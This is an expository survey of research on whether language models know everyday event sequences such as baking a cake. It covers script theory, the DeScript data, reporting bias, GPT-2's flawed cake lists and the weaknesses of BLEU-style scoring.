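# Zero-shot prompting as a measure of what language models know about everyday event sequences

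## Everyday scripts and what a prompt can show about them

A script, in psychology and artificial intelligence, is the usual sequence of events in a familiar activity, such as eating at a restaurant, riding a bus or baking a cake. Most adults know hundreds of scripts but seldom need to spell one out. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have the same kind of knowledge. The most direct test is zero-shot prompting, in which the researcher names an activity and the model writes out its events without examples or training for the task. A good answer is strong evidence that the model knows the script, but bad answers, which are common in the research, are much harder to interpret.

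### The restaurant and the cake

The idea of a script comes from Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale University, and the psychologist Robert Abelson. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) used scripts to account for what people know about everyday situations, and a separate concept, the plan, for new ones. *Using Knowledge to Understand* (Schank, 1975) set out a restaurant script from the customer's point of view. It has four scenes, and each action creates the conditions for the next. First, the customer enters, finds a table and sits down. Next, the customer gets a menu, decides what to order and tells the waitress. The customer then receives the food and eats it. Finally, the customer asks for the check, leaves a tip, pays the cashier and leaves the restaurant.

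Schank used scripts to explain how people understand stories. In one of the paper's examples, John goes into a restaurant, finds his hamburger tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The story doesn't introduce the waitress or the chef, or mention that John sat down, but readers fill in these details without noticing. The script also allows for variation. In a cafeteria, customers pick up their food instead of ordering it, but they still eat and pay. Scripts depend on experience, and Schank wrote that someone who has never been to a football game has no script for one.

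In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) examined whether people share these sequences. They asked 161 Stanford undergraduates to each list, in order, about 20 actions that people generally perform in one situation, such as attending a lecture or visiting a doctor. The 33 students assigned the restaurant listed 730 actions in total, of which only four were each listed by only one student.

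That agreement depended on how the experimenters worded the question. Bower and colleagues had also tried asking for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, and the replies varied widely. Students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures, or complained about the wait at the doctor's. They had all sat through lectures and knew how one goes, but this request didn't get them to describe it.

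For language models the favourite example is a cake. Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, print a sequence that one person wrote for it. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. collect the ingredients
2. combine the cake mix with eggs and water
3. pour the batter into a pan
4. switch the oven on
5. bake the cake at the right temperature
6. take it out to cool
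7. switch the oven off
8. make the frosting
9. spread it on the cake
10. serve
11. put any leftovers in the fridge

Researchers call such a list an event sequence description. The short phrase that names the activity, "baking a cake", is the scenario.

The cake sequence comes from *DeScript*, a 2016 collection by Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues. They paid 320 native English speakers, through an online marketplace for small jobs, to describe everyday activities in short sentences. They gathered 100 sequences for each of 40 scenarios, at 20 cents per sequence, with 5 to 16 events in each. They discarded 7% of the sequences because the language was unclear or the writer had misunderstood the task. Later studies use the rest as reference sequences for scoring a model's output.

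No single version is correct. Three other cake sequences that Wanzare and colleagues print have 7, 10 and 16 events. One writer preheats the oven second, another fourth and another eighth. One begins by buying the cake mix, another by taking the box off the shelf. Experts who reviewed ten of the scenarios excluded about a tenth of the event descriptions because they occurred only once or did not really belong to the script. They excluded storing leftovers in the fridge, so by their standard the last step in the list above is an error.

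Modi and Titov (2014), in *Learning Semantic Script Knowledge with Event Embeddings*, note that valid sequences for the same activity can differ in vocabulary, level of detail, the order of some events, and which optional events they include. Their sequence for making coffee starts with going to the coffee maker, a step many people would not mention. Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *proScript*, allow for differences in order by representing a script as a graph, in which an arrow from one event to another means that the first must happen before the second. Gathering the ingredients and turning on the oven have no arrow between them, so either can come first.

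### Scripts and procedures

The largest recent tests use procedures. A procedure is a goal with ordered steps for reaching it, and ordinary people need not know it. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages on 14 topics, including how to glaze nuts in a slow cooker and how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment, which takes a notary, a letter to every co-owner and a 30-day wait. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 6,885 procedures in 81 categories from the how-to site wikiHow, including how to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour and how to check how long a Linux computer has been running.

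Only some of this is script knowledge. Credentialed experts co-wrote 96.1% of the wikiHow articles behind Rahmani and colleagues' test, which suggests that many of the articles cover more than everyday tasks like taking a shower. A model that leaves out the 30-day wait makes what Chang and colleagues call a critical failure, an error serious enough to stop a procedure from reaching its goal, but most adults would leave it out too. When the same researchers recruited people to judge model output, they first screened out the procedures that require specialised knowledge. A low score on a mixture like this may come largely from the specialised procedures, in which case it is weak evidence of what a model knows about everyday events.

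The scenarios in DeScript also vary in how similarly people describe them. Wanzare and colleagues measured how many words the sequences for each scenario have in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 40 scenarios, taking a shower scored highest, at 0.46, and renovating a room scored lowest, at 0.2. People shower in roughly the same way, whereas renovation takes some expertise and people go about it differently.

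### What writers leave out

Wanzare and colleagues had to pay people to state the obvious because ordinary writing mostly omits it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme named this problem reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They looked up word counts in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

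The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, partly explains this. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it", an example from Gordon and Van Durme. People also prefer to write about interesting events, such as murder, over ordinary ones, such as breathing. As a result, text can describe the unusual case more often than the usual one. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) reports that English Wikipedia describes fires as cold 238 times and as hot 173 times.

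The events in a script that everyone takes for granted may be the ones that text mentions least. A restaurant review describes the food and perhaps a rude waiter, but not the reviewer sitting down. A program that learned about restaurants by counting words in reviews would learn a script with too much about the food and too little about routine steps like sitting down.

Still, text can imply knowledge that it doesn't state. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences such as "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that people have two, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", where "but" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Some kinds of writing also state the steps of everyday activities explicitly. *MCScript2.0* (2019) describes a collection of stories whose writers were told to tell them "as if talking to a child", and such stories mention many script events. Recipes list the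 steps of cooking. The bias therefore probably matters less for baking a cake than for taking a shower, for which hardly anyone writes instructions.

How much reporting bias limits language models has varied with their size. Earlier studies found that small models, including GPT-2, exaggerated the bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested larger models, including GPT-3, on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some forms of the bias. But colour is an easy case, because it takes one word per object, while a script takes about ten events in a workable order. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) is more guarded about events. It describes models as overcoming the bias to some extent, but still counts it among the reasons they have trouble telling likely events from unlikely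 ones. The concern persists for models trained on pictures and captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines whether people who write captions need specific instructions before they include what they would otherwise leave out.

Reporting bias is a good reason to suspect that a model, especially a small one, might lack script knowledge, but it cannot show that any particular model does.

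### How a language model continues a text

A generative language model produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model then computes the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step:

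P(y₁, …, y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_{N−1})

Here x is the text that the user supplied, and y₁ to y_N are the tokens that the model adds.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text. A model with no other training is called a base model, and it has no special tendency to do what a user wants. If it is given the words "Here are the steps for baking a cake:", it will continue with something that often follows such words in the training text. That could be a numbered list of steps, but it could just as well be a list of ingredients or a blogger's memories of a grandmother's kitchen.

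Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses, makes the list more likely. It turns a base model into the kind of model people use as a chatbot. This matters when comparing studies from different years, because GPT-2 was a base model and most models researchers test today are instruction-tuned.

A prompt is the text given to the model. A zero-shot prompt contains the request and no worked examples. A few-shot prompt includes one or more, such as complete sequences for riding a bus and washing one's hair, before the request for the steps in baking a cake. The examples show what kind of list the researcher wants but don't change the model's internal numbers. Fine-tuning does change them, by training the model further on examples of the task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on a very broad range of tasks.

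Elicitation is anything a researcher does to get a model to show knowledge or ability it already has, such as rewording a prompt or adding examples. Fine-tuning is a borderline case because it may also teach the model something new.

### From one missing event to the whole sequence

For more than a decade, the usual test of script knowledge was the narrative cloze test, in which a program predicts one missing event rather than a full sequence. Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky introduced it in 2008. The test takes the events that involve one person in a news story, removes one of them and has a program rank candidates for the gap. *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test* (Chambers, 2017) gives an example in which the police arrest Jon, he escapes and he flees the country. If the last event is removed, a program that has learned what usually follows an escape should rank "fled"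 near the top.

In *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015) gave 17,836 of these gaps to a general-purpose language model far simpler than today's. It beat the methods designed for learning scripts by 27% on the average rank of the right answer. They concluded that either language models were a better way to learn scripts or the test was a poor way to measure script learning.

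Chambers found a fault in how researchers had come to run the test. They had begun to generate the gaps automatically instead of having a person choose events that mattered to the scenario, and forms of the word "said" made up 20% of the data. One chain of ten events contained "said" five times, so a program that always guessed "said" would fill half the gaps correctly. Under the original rules, which counted each event once, the same program would have got one in six. High scores on this version of the test came largely from knowing which verbs are common in news reports.

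Asking a model to write the whole sequence removes that shortcut. The model has to produce the events, leave out those that belong elsewhere and put the rest in a workable order. Sakaguchi and colleagues cite Chambers's criticism as their reason for evaluating entire scripts, and Sancheti and Rudinger add that training optimises language models to fill gaps. But a model can also fail this harder task because it misinterpreted the request or could not keep to a list, even if it has learned how cakes are made.

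### Reading good and bad answers

Sancheti and Rudinger ask whether script knowledge is "present and accessible" in a model. Knowledge could be present without being accessible, so it helps to distinguish all the knowledge in a model, the knowledge that some method of elicitation can bring out, and the knowledge that appears in response to a bare request, without examples, hints or extra training. Each category includes the next, and a zero-shot test directly measures only the last and smallest.

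A good answer is fairly safe evidence that a model knows the script, because a model is very unlikely to produce ten relevant events in a workable order by luck. It might, however, have copied them. Chang and colleagues tested this by training two open models, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, on a set of web documents up to ten times over, then asking for the procedures in those documents. The models became far better at predicting the documents' wording, but the share of answers with no critical failure rose much less, from 14.0% to at most 17.3% for the smaller model and from 33.3% to at most 39.4% for the larger. Rahmani and colleagues tested 12 models on 214 wikiHow procedures published in 2026, after 11 of the models had been released. With this new material, scores and rankings on the comprehension tasks barely changed. Both checks concern procedures. For an everyday script, the worry about copying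 is hard even to state precisely, because the web has thousands of cake recipes, and someone who has absorbed the pattern common to them does know how a cake gets made.

Lenient scoring can also give a model a good result when it lacks the knowledge. Language models write smoothly, which hides gaps. In Chang and colleagues' first trials with human judges, some judges passed procedures with indisputable failures because the text read well. Others made the opposite mistake and marked any departure from the reference as critical.

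A poor answer can have several explanations. The model may lack the knowledge, which is plausible for events that people rarely write down because of reporting bias. Or it may have misread the request, as the Stanford students did when they heard "boring story" and wrote about boredom. A base model that continues a prompt about baking steps with a list of ingredients has also misread the request, though the ingredients may be correct.

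The model may also not have learned the answer format. Sancheti and Rudinger tried BART and T5 alongside GPT-2, but those two models returned only the prompt or special markers such as padding. Since these outputs contained no events, they give no evidence either way about what the models know about cakes. This explanation is probably weaker now. Chang and colleagues followed several Olmo models through training and found that formatting errors, such as repeated steps or the wrong number of steps, dropped early and then levelled off while the procedures kept improving.

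Finally, the scoring may have missed a good answer. In one of Rahmani and colleagues' examples, the reference answer uses the command "uptime -p" on a Linux computer, and the model's answer uses plain "uptime". Both commands show how long the machine has been running. Their scoring method counted the model's answer as correct, but a word-by-word comparison would have given it a lower score. It would also give a lower score to a baking script that lists preheating the oven second instead of eighth.

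A model can score lower than its knowledge warrants because it misread the request, had not mastered the format, or gave a good answer that the scoring missed. Researchers can, at least in principle, tell these undercounts apart by changing one part of the test at a time. New wording should help if the model misread the request, worked examples should help with the format, and a better scoring method should credit good answers that the old one rejected. If the model lacks the knowledge, none of these changes should help much unless the change itself supplies what was missing. This is hard to avoid, because a worked example about baking bread already contains many of the steps for baking a cake, and fine-tuning on a few thousand scripts can supply even more.

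## Asking a model to write the whole sequence

In a study that appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2022, Sancheti and Rudinger began by simply asking the large versions of GPT-2, BART and T5 to write a script, without training them on any scripts. The large GPT-2 has 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which makes it very small by current standards.

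They wrote 16 prompts by hand, each joining an opening to a continuation. One opening was "here is a sequence of events that happen while baking a cake:" and another was "describe baking a cake in small sequences of short sentences:". The continuation was empty, a list number, or the first few events of the script, which the researchers chose after looking at human-written sequences. The number made the model more likely to write a list. The events also showed how finely to divide the activity, though they supplied part of the answer. Capital letters made no significant difference.

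### GPT-2's attempts at a cake

Sancheti and Rudinger print eight of GPT-2's outputs for baking a cake, and nobody could bake one from any of them. One prompt consisted of an opening and nothing else. GPT-2 continued it with a list that, slightly reworded, runs:

1. bake the cake
2. cool it
3. serve it at the table
4. put the dessert on the table
5. put the cake in a baking pan
6. move it to the oven
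7. put it in the middle of the oven and bake it
8. leave it there until it is done
9. take it out and put it on a plate
10. move it to a cake rack
11. put it on a cake plate

The most obvious fault is the order, since the cake reaches the table three steps before it goes into the oven. The list also repeats events, such as serving the cake, and omits everything before the pan, including buying, measuring and mixing the ingredients. However, the list has two parts that are each roughly in order. Steps 1 to 4 briefly describe the end of the activity, and steps 5 to 11 go through the baking again in more detail. The only clearly backward move is from the table to the baking pan.

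Two other outputs are hardly lists of events. One is a recipe that gives quantities of butter, sugar, eggs, vanilla and buttermilk, then describes beating the butter and sugar until fluffy and sifting in the flour, which the ingredient list omits. The other is a chatty article whose narrator wants a "soft and moist" cake, advises readers to get "a couple of ovens" and calls mixers "really, really good". Almost all of the article is irrelevant to the script.

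The recipe is different because its instructions are mostly sound. It leaves out the pan, the oven and the cooling, but it also breaks off mid-sentence while the mixer is still running. A length limit probably cut it short, and the missing events may have come later. Sancheti and Rudinger set a maximum length of 150 when they generated scripts in their later experiments, and they may have used a similar limit here.

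The outputs improved when the researchers supplied the first events. One list starts well: get a cake mix, gather the other ingredients, preheat the oven to 350, then add flour, egg, sugar and oil. But the step "add in your flour and mix by hand" appears five times, four of them in a row, and the list ends at step 16 by adding salt, without baking the cake. Another list repeatedly alternates between baking for ten minutes and getting out "the oven lid" to turn it on.

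### Why BART and T5 returned nothing

BART and T5 returned only the prompt or padding, in large part because they were trained to repair corrupted text rather than to continue text as GPT-2 was.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) illustrates T5's training with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". Software replaces "for inviting" and "last" with markers, and T5 has to produce the missing words, with a marker before each piece. A version of T5 trained only this way has therefore never received intact text or had to write any. A cake prompt has no gaps, so it gives such a model nothing to fill in. The original T5 had also trained on some labelled tasks, so this explanation fits it a little less well.

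BART's training was similar but required the model to write more. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, describe hiding 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffling the sentences, and training the model to reproduce the original. The correct output for an undamaged document is the same document, so BART did roughly what its training had rewarded when it returned the cake prompt unchanged.

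Lewis and colleagues also found a weakness in BART. They compared small versions of it with a plain language model on several tasks. On one of these, writing long answers to open questions, the plain model was better at predicting what people had written, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) of 21.4 against 24.2 for the best version of BART. That version beat the plain model on all the other tasks. Lewis and colleagues suggest that BART has more trouble when the input does little to determine the answer, and a dozen-word prompt about baking a cake also leaves the answer largely open.

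T5 has failed in nearly the same way on tasks unrelated to scripts. Lester and colleagues tested five sizes of T5 on language-understanding tasks, most of which needed only a short label as an answer. They left the models unchanged and trained only a short prefix added before the input. On many tasks the three middle sizes, including the large version, never learned to output a valid label and scored 0%. The two most common errors were copying parts of the input and returning an empty string.

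Further training on ordinary text continuation helped at every size, although the biggest model gained little. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) describes this adaptation as a way to turn models like T5 into better text generators. The adaptation needs no examples of the task, so running the cake prompts on an adapted T5 would be a fairer test of its script knowledge. The test might still underestimate that knowledge, because Lester and colleagues found that adapted T5 models did far worse than similarly sized GPT-3 models on GPT-3's hand-written prompts.

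The clearest evidence that such a model can know more than it returns comes from translation. In *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners*, Patel, Li and colleagues (2022) gave mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, two sample translations and a new sentence, with a blank where its translation should go. The model often filled the blank with only the beginning of a translation. So they added the first word of its output to the prompt and asked again, repeating this until the model produced a stop signal. Scores for overlap with human translations rose from 1.9 to 20.1 for English to Russian and from 5.6 to 26.9 for Russian to English. The model's parameters did not change, so the first request had missed most of what it could do.

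A translation prompt gives far more help than a cake prompt, since the source sentence determines most of the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that T5 could have written a good baking script. BART wrote event lists after Sancheti and Rudinger trained it on scripts, but the lists were worse than GPT-2's. BART may have had little knowledge of event sequences before that training, but its failure to write a list is very weak evidence of that.

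### Does GPT-2 have an "incomplete understanding"?

Sancheti and Rudinger conclude that GPT-2 "has an incomplete understanding of scripts". Its outputs are poor, and bad scoring can't explain this, because anyone who reads them can see the faults. Automatic scores for overlap with human sequences were also low for every wording of the prompt.

Some of the outputs look more like misread requests. A base model like GPT-2 could naturally follow "these are the things that happen when you bake a cake:" with a recipe. In another output, it listed a few steps, added questions such as "what is that crust?" and then discussed how to rewrite the example as a shorter sentence. The prompt had asked for "short sentences", and GPT-2 continued as if sentence length were the subject. This output and the article show little about what GPT-2 knows about cakes, but the recipe suggests that it knows more than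 its lists contain.

Another likely cause of the loops is that language models of that period often repeated themselves whatever the subject. Patel and colleagues, for example, used a common setting in text-generation software to remove any text that followed a repeated sequence in mT5's translations. GPT-2's loops may therefore have little to do with what it knows about baking, even though a person who added flour five times would seem not to know how to bake. A loop also uses up the space in which later events could have appeared, so it causes omissions too.

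Even the misplaced serving step is ambiguous evidence of what the model knows. GPT-2 writes from left to right and, unlike a person, cannot go back to insert or cross out an event. The prompt for that list ended with "when you bake a cake", which probably made baking a likely first event. Once the list had opened with a baked cake, the pan and the oven could only come later.

The remaining errors are in outputs that stayed on the subject, kept to a list and didn't loop. In one list, the batter comes out of the oven without going in, and the cook must put the cake in its tray before taking it out. In another, which does repeat itself, the frosting sets while the cake is still in the oven. Neither misreading nor trouble with lists explains these errors well, and they are the best support for Sancheti and Rudinger's conclusion. GPT-2 had learned fragments of the script, such as the pan coming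 before the oven and the oven before the cooling rack, but could not reliably assemble them. "Incomplete" is a fair word for that. But the eight printed outputs, all for one scenario, cannot show how much more GPT-2 knew than it wrote.

### A daily routine from GPT-4o-mini

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 16 prompts on a current model. *ScEdit* (2025) says that large language models have made script generation more feasible. Some researchers now use a model's script as the standard for measuring people, which also suggests that models have improved. There are still many failures in the 2026 tests of whole procedures, though some are on specialised tasks.

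In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) studied how people move from one idea to the next as they tell a story. They recruited 1,100 people to type the story of Cinderella and describe people's usual daily routine. To match each sentence to a part of the routine, they used a standard list of events from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

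First they told the model to "List the main events in the daily routine of an average person", as a numbered list with one sentence per event. They made this request ten times, each time in a fresh session. GPT-4o-mini then compared the resulting sentences in pairs and judged whether both described the same event, and a clustering algorithm grouped the ones that matched. The researchers kept a group if it appeared in at least seven of the ten lists, and put the groups in their most common order. Shortened, the result is:

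1. wake up
2. wash and get dressed
3. eat breakfast
4. travel to work or school
5. work or study
6. take breaks
7. have lunch
8. travel home
9. have dinner
10. wind down and get ready for bed
11. go to sleep

The list has none of the obvious faults in GPT-2's cake scripts. Its one oddity is that the full description of step 5 runs to the end of the working day, but breaks and lunch come afterwards. This happens because overlapping events have to be listed in a single sequence, and human-written scripts have the same problem. The comparison with GPT-2 is unfair, however, because GPT-4o-mini had a different scenario. The seven-out-of-ten rule would also have removed any irrelevant event that appeared in only a few lists, so the consensus can be better than most of the lists behind it.

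Writing out a script is also easier than keeping to one. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) argues that models playing roles in a scene can be fluent from moment to moment and still lose track of the script and its obligations, such as paying before leaving a restaurant.

### What the consensus can stand for

The eleven events fit how people describe a day. Nour and colleagues found that participants' accounts tended to move forward through the events in the model's order. Participants also paused longer between sentences that were further apart in a representation built from those events, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the sentences' general meaning. The effect was smaller for the routine than for Cinderella. Classifiers could assign sentences to events with more than 80% accuracy, but the correct answers came from GPT-4o-mini, so this shows only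 that the classifiers had learned to reproduce that model's labels.

Agreement among the ten lists is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people. When Bower and colleagues' students listed the same restaurant actions, each drew on their own experience of restaurants. The ten samples from GPT-4o-mini all come from the same parameters, so an event that appears in every list may be one everybody includes or one this model always adds.

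Using several models might not solve the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended queries. The 50 most similar answers to a query came, on average, from about eight models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, when answers to the same question naturally resemble each other. They still found some similarity beyond that. Correct accounts of a routine should agree, so some similarity between scripts is desirable, but models that learned from similar text could also share a mistake.

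GPT-4o-mini's routine describes a weekday for someone who travels to a job or a school. It suits a retired person, a night nurse or a parent at home with a baby much less well. It is a conventional picture of a day rather than an average of real days. *XChoice* (2026) reports such averages from the American Time Use Survey. Across 4,307 people, the average day had 247 minutes of work, 266 of leisure, 578 of sleep and personal care, and 349 of everything else, with wide differences between individuals. Few people can live that average day, since its four hours of work presumably come from averaging full working days with days off.

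For some purposes the conventional picture is the right one. Nour and colleagues, for example, asked participants about "people's daily routine" rather than their own. But all the participants lived in the United Kingdom and had grown up speaking only English, and about 60% had a university degree. The good fit shows that this group shares the picture, but not that they live that way or that people elsewhere would describe the same day.

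The researchers also excluded accounts of the routine in which more than 71% of the sentences matched none of the eleven events. This removed the people whose accounts fit the standard worst, but they were only about 15 of the 1,000 who had passed the attention checks, so excluding them probably made little difference to the results. Nour and colleagues consider their assumption of a simple, known structure common to everyone a significant limitation.

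A model can also underrepresent some everyday activities. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 176 people and GPT-4o to invent ways to pass the time in a room full of ordinary objects. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of the people's ideas but only 3% of GPT-4o's, or 5% when the prompt included a participant's values and thinking style. Because the task involved choosing activities rather than ordering events, it is only indirect evidence about scripts. But the eleven-event routine also omits cleaning, shopping and childcare. People might leave these out of a list of main events too, and checking this would require lists written by people.

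Researchers in neighbouring fields do compare model output with human data. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, used models to estimate how familiar English words are, and stress the need to check such estimates against human ratings. Their estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.8, and at 0.9 after fine-tuning. *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared diaries that a model wrote without being shown examples with diaries from a real household survey. The model's diaries were at least as realistic as those produced by the classical methods tested, but the study leaves open whether they are equally accurate for different social groups and places.

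Human checks matter even more if a model's script becomes the reference sequence for scoring other models. If the reference omits a step most people consider essential, a model that also omits it would lose no marks, while one that includes it could be marked down. Human-written sequences already exist for the 40 scenarios in DeScript, so researchers could easily compare a model's version with them before relying on it.

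## Scoring a written sequence

Reading eight cake scripts takes a minute, but researchers comparing several models on 40 activities or 7,000 procedures need to give each script a numerical score. The older method counts the words that a script shares with sequences written by people. The newer one has a second language model read the script and look for mistakes. Either method can give a low score to a script that would work in practice or a high score to one that wouldn't.

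### Counting shared words

The best-known word-matching score, BLEU, comes from machine translation, where Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed it as an automatic way to evaluate translations. The reasoning, according to *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013), is that a good translation will share many short runs of words with translations by people. The formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

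Here p₁ is the fraction of single words in the output that also occur in a reference, p₂ is the same fraction for runs of two words, and so on up to four. A run counts only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so a model gains nothing by repeating "add flour" more often than the reference does. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

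Suppose the reference for taking a train is "buy ticket, get on train" and a model writes "purchase a ticket, board the train". They mean the same thing but share only the words "ticket" and "train". No run of two or more words matches, so p₂, p₃ and p₄ are zero, which makes the score zero.

BLEU was designed for whole documents, in which some four-word runs nearly always match. Researchers often smooth the counts for short texts, as Sancheti and Rudinger did by adding 1. One common version adds 1 to both the number of matches and the total for each run length above one word. With this smoothing, the model's script scores 0.23. The table compares it with a script that uses the reference's words but puts boarding the train before buying the ticket.

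| Matches with "buy ticket, get on train" | "purchase a ticket, board the train" | "get on train, buy ticket" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 2 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Two-word runs | 0 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Three-word runs | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Four-word runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Smoothed BLEU | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The script in the wrong order scores more than twice as high as the correct one.

In practice the first problem is less severe, because Sancheti and Rudinger compared each output with many human sequences for the same scenario. "Purchase a ticket" gets credit if any of the writers used those words. But having many references also makes it easier for a poor script to score well. A script that includes "turn on the oven" and later "preheat the oven" can get credit for both phrases by matching different writers' sequences, although the phrases describe one event.

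BLEU is also a weak check for missing events. It measures how much of the output occurs in the references, and only the brevity penalty lowers the score for omissions. When there are several references, the reference length r is usually that of the one closest in length to the output. The human sequences in DeScript vary widely in length, so a cake script that ends before the cake goes into the oven could match a short reference in length and incur no brevity penalty.

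### BLEU against human ratings

To find out whether BLEU tracked quality, Sancheti and Rudinger rated 140 scripts themselves, without knowing which version of the model or which prompt format had produced each one. The scripts came from GPT-2 after training on DeScript, some of them with automatic corrections. The two researchers gave three ratings:

- **Relevance:** the percentage of events that belong to the scenario.
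- **Order:** the percentage of consecutive pairs of events in the right order, counting only pairs in which both raters considered both events relevant.
- **Missing events:** a score from 1 (none or almost none missing) to 4 (severe omissions).

The raters agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for relevance and 0.61 for order. For missing events, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.64.

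BLEU did not correlate significantly with any of the ratings. The coefficients were 0.23 for relevance, −0.06 for order and −0.49 for missing events, all with p above 0.1. Sancheti and Rudinger were surprised and concluded that the field needed better automatic scores for whole scripts.

The result is weaker evidence against BLEU than it sounds. The corrected published averages for the seven prompt formats give almost the same coefficients (0.22, −0.08 and −0.50), so the calculation probably used only seven data points. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The coefficient for missing events also has the expected sign, since a lower rating there means fewer omissions. The seven formats differed little in quality, with relevance, for example, ranging only from 82.7% to 86.3%.

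BLEU may therefore distinguish decent scripts from terrible ones even if it is useless for choosing between two decent ones. Untrained GPT-2 scored between 3.1 and 6.2 out of 100, depending on the prompt format, and rose above 30 after training. A gap that large is hard to explain by word choice alone, although training on DeScript would also have taught the model the clipped style of its references. The near-zero correlation with order is the most worrying of the three, because the train example shows how it could arise.

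### How much people agree

A low overlap with one person's script means little if another person's script would overlap with it no more. The students in Bower and colleagues' experiment agreed closely as a group. When the researchers split the students for each activity into two halves and compared how often each half mentioned each action, the correlations ranged from 0.80 for visiting a doctor to 0.88 for eating at a restaurant. Few actions for any activity came from only one student. Even for visiting a doctor, which had the fewest students, only 36 of the 528 mentions were of actions that no other student listed.

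Individual lists differed much more. At least a quarter of the students mentioned each of 25 restaurant actions, including putting a napkin on one's lap and getting one's coat. Only six of these were in the most popular group: being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. The cutoff for that group ranged from 55% to 75% of students, depending on the activity. Each student listed about 20 actions, so most of any one list fell outside these six.

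Bower and colleagues also combined paraphrases and synonyms before counting. Their figures therefore measure agreement about events, whereas BLEU would have scored "pay the bill" and "settle the check" as nearly unrelated. They also point out that two accounts of the same script may have no events in common. If the script runs from *a* to *g*, one account can mention *a*, *c*, *e* and *g*, and another *b*, *d* and *f*.

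Kintsch and Mannes (1987), in *Generating Scripts From Memory*, found a similar mixture when they asked six people to explain three routine activities as if to a stranger from another culture. More than half of the responses were given by most of the six, and the rest by fewer people. Only 1% of responses were out of their natural order.

Written sequences still differ when everyone has to use the same vocabulary. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) uses VirtualHome, a simulated household in which people write programs for tasks such as watching television. Each step combines one of 42 basic actions with an object. One program for "relax on sofa" has seven steps: walk to the living room, walk to the television, find the television, find the sofa, sit on it, turn to the television and watch.

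Huang and colleagues compared two programs by finding the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order, allowing for gaps, and dividing its length by that of the longer program. Someone who relaxes without the television might write only three of the seven steps: walk to the living room, find the sofa and sit. That program would score 3/7, or 0.43, against the seven-step program, although it is also a good way to relax on a sofa.

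Huang and colleagues found that the highest overlap between human-written programs for the same task was 0.489 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that scored 0.45 would resemble a person about as closely as people resemble each other, but a reader who took 1 as the target would think it had got about half the task wrong. Most tasks had only one human program for comparison, so a model's program was unlikely to be compared with one that took the same approach. Huang and colleagues used this measure only where human evaluation was impractical.

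Sakaguchi and colleagues set a human baseline differently, by counting the edits that scripts needed. Scripts written by people needed 2.98 edits on average, and scripts from their best trained model needed 4.97. Three edits is a lot for a script of only about five events, so it would be unfair to expect a model's scripts to need none.

### More than one right order

Many scripts are only partially ordered, as in Sakaguchi and colleagues' graphs, where some pairs of events have a required order and others don't. Even one event that can move multiplies the number of correct scripts. Suppose baking a cake consists of gathering the ingredients, mixing the batter, pouring it into the pan and putting the pan in the oven, in that order, plus preheating the oven at some point before the last step. The preheating can go in any of four places, so there are four correct lists, but only one of them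 gets full marks when scored against a single reference. Two independent chains of events, such as making a cake and making its frosting, produce many more correct lists because the cook can interleave them in any way.

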